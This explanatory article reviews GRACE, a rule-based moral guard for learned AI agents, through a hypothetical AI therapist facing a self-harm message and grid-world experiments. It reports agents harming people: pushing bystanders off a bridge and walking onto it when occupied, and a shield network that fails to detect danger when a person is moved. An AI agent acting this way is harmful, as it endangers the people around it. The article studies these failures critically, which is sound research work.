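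The moral module works with types of action because moral reasons rarely concern single steps. People have reasons to respect privacy, for example, but not to produce one sequence of words instead of another. Matching steps to types is difficult because whether a phone call counts as reporting a risk may depend on who answers and what happens next. Jahn and colleagues accept that the test for whether a step belongs to a type may be only probabilistic in some settings.

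The moral module's knowledge is a "reason theory", a set of default rules with priorities among them. The theory can start incomplete. A moral advisor, which may be a person, a committee or another normative system, watches the agent. When the agent does something wrong, the advisor names the type of action it should have taken and the reason for it, and the moral module adds a rule. The designers intend this process to handle unforeseen exceptions. They expect that what counts as a reason will usually stay the same between contexts, and that new settings will add exceptions without undermining the existing theory. A particularist would deny this. The published theory also has no counterpart to Horty's exclusion rules, only priorities, so it can represent a reason that is outweighed more naturally than one that no longer counts as a reason in a given context.

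### A conflict in therapy

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary AI therapist, while stressing that they don't recommend the hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. The therapist starts with two rules:

- δ₁: if information is private, protect it.
- δ₂: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

δ₂ has priority over δ₁. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. δ₁ applies because the patient's location is private, but δ₂ does not, because the message contains no request. The only permissible action type is therefore "protect the location". The therapist does nothing because this prevents it from sending help to the park.

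The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a third rule and ranks it above every rule that applied in the case, which here means only δ₁:

- δ₃: if harm is foreseeable, report it.

Later a patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply:

| Pair of rules | Can the therapist follow both? | Result |
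|---|---|---|
| Protect the location, follow the wish | Yes | No conflict |
| Protect the location, report the risk | No | Reporting has priority |
| Follow the wish, report the risk | No | No priority, so both remain permissible |

The moral module passes both "follow the wish" and "report the risk" to the learned agent, which has to choose between them. The agent may estimate how likely the patient is to act and whether an intervention would succeed, or consider which option better serves its goal of providing good therapy. In the example, it decides to report and proposes a call. The guard checks the call and might reject it if, for instance, the number does not belong to an emergency service.

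A learned agent is useful in this example because a few rules would do badly at estimating the danger from a conversation. But this also leaves the most serious moral choice in the case to the part of the system that people can't inspect. The guard would also have let the agent respect the wish and do nothing, so a record of the reasoning would show that both options were permissible without explaining why the agent chose one of them.

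The arrangement has another consequence that Jahn and colleagues do not discuss. The duty to report has defeated the duty to protect the patient's location, so protecting the location is no longer in the permissible set. If the agent follows the wish and does not report, then, taken literally, the guard has no ground for stopping it from revealing the location to someone not involved in a rescue, as long as this doesn't count as intervening. A better rule would lift the duty of privacy only for making the report.

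The advisor could settle the main conflict with one more correction. If the system handled that correction as before, it would rank δ₃ above δ₂, and every foreseeable harm would then override every wish. That might be right for a threat of suicide, but not for a patient who mentions smoking and asks the therapist to keep it private. The advisor would have to distinguish between kinds of harm, and would probably discover the need to do so only after a mistake. In therapy, such a mistake can lead to a patient's death, so designers would want the advisor to work through simulated cases before any patient used the system.

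### What the prototypes showed

Jahn and colleagues say that two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, show the approach is feasible, but their paper includes no measurements. The available results come from a forerunner of GRACE. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed a module that derives a shield from a reason theory and improves through feedback from a "moral judge". Dargasz built and tested an agent along these lines.

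The agent delivers packages in a small grid world with a river and a narrow bridge. It can push people it meets on the bridge into the water by walking into them, and other people may fall in and drown. During training, the moral judge taught it to rescue people and not to push them, with rescue taking priority. The agent then ran for 1,000 episodes. Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards for deliveries, rescues and not pushing anyone.

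| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent learned the intended rules and followed them, pushing people only in the 44 episodes where the two duties conflicted. But these pushes were unnecessary, since the reward-trained agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reached the swimmer in time. The reason-based agent could not find this solution because its logic treated the duties as incompatible and handed control to a network trained only to rescue people quickly. The reward-trained agent also learned where people fell in and waited there, which explains why it rescued more people.

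Dargasz defends the priority by noting that the judge did not know how long a swimmer could survive or how likely a collision was to push someone in. An agent that relies on the exact timing of one environment may also fail in another. But a fixed priority does not adapt when the odds change. In 1,000 further trials that all began with a conflict, each collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and the swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent rescued the swimmer in 761 trials and pushed the other person into the water in 456. With a 30% chance of drowning at each step, it made only 413 rescues and still pushed 450 people into the water. The reason theory contained no probabilities, so the agent could not weigh a small delay against a large risk of pushing someone in.

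The experiments also showed that an agent can derive a duty and still fail to carry it out. The agent derived the same duty as the judge, but the judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, while the network responsible for the duty had learned only to avoid collisions. The agent therefore walked onto the bridge while it was occupied.

Moral reasoning and practical skill were not fully separable either. When a person permanently blocked one of two bridges, an agent trained without the shield kept trying to cross there and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the shield took the other bridge and delivered every package. But the modular design made some repairs easier. After Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent completed only 99 rescues in 396 episodes that needed one, and retraining just the rescue network solved the problem.

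### What remains untested

The component that prevented pushing was a small neural network, which blocked an action when its risk estimate exceeded 0.8. When Dargasz moved a stationary person to a different bridge, the network failed to detect the danger and the agent pushed the person off. The GRACE design specifies a guard with a symbolic core, which these experiments did not test. Jahn and colleagues have not yet chosen a temporal logic for describing types of action, and they hope to generate the guard automatically from such descriptions.

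They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and increases computing time, how reliably agents follow the norms in unfamiliar situations, and how good the system's justifications are. They also want to find out whether the system can learn from human advisors. In the bridge experiments, the moral judge was a short program that always applied the same rules. A human committee may disagree about a case, change its mind, or give the right verdict for a reason that doesn't carry over to the next case.
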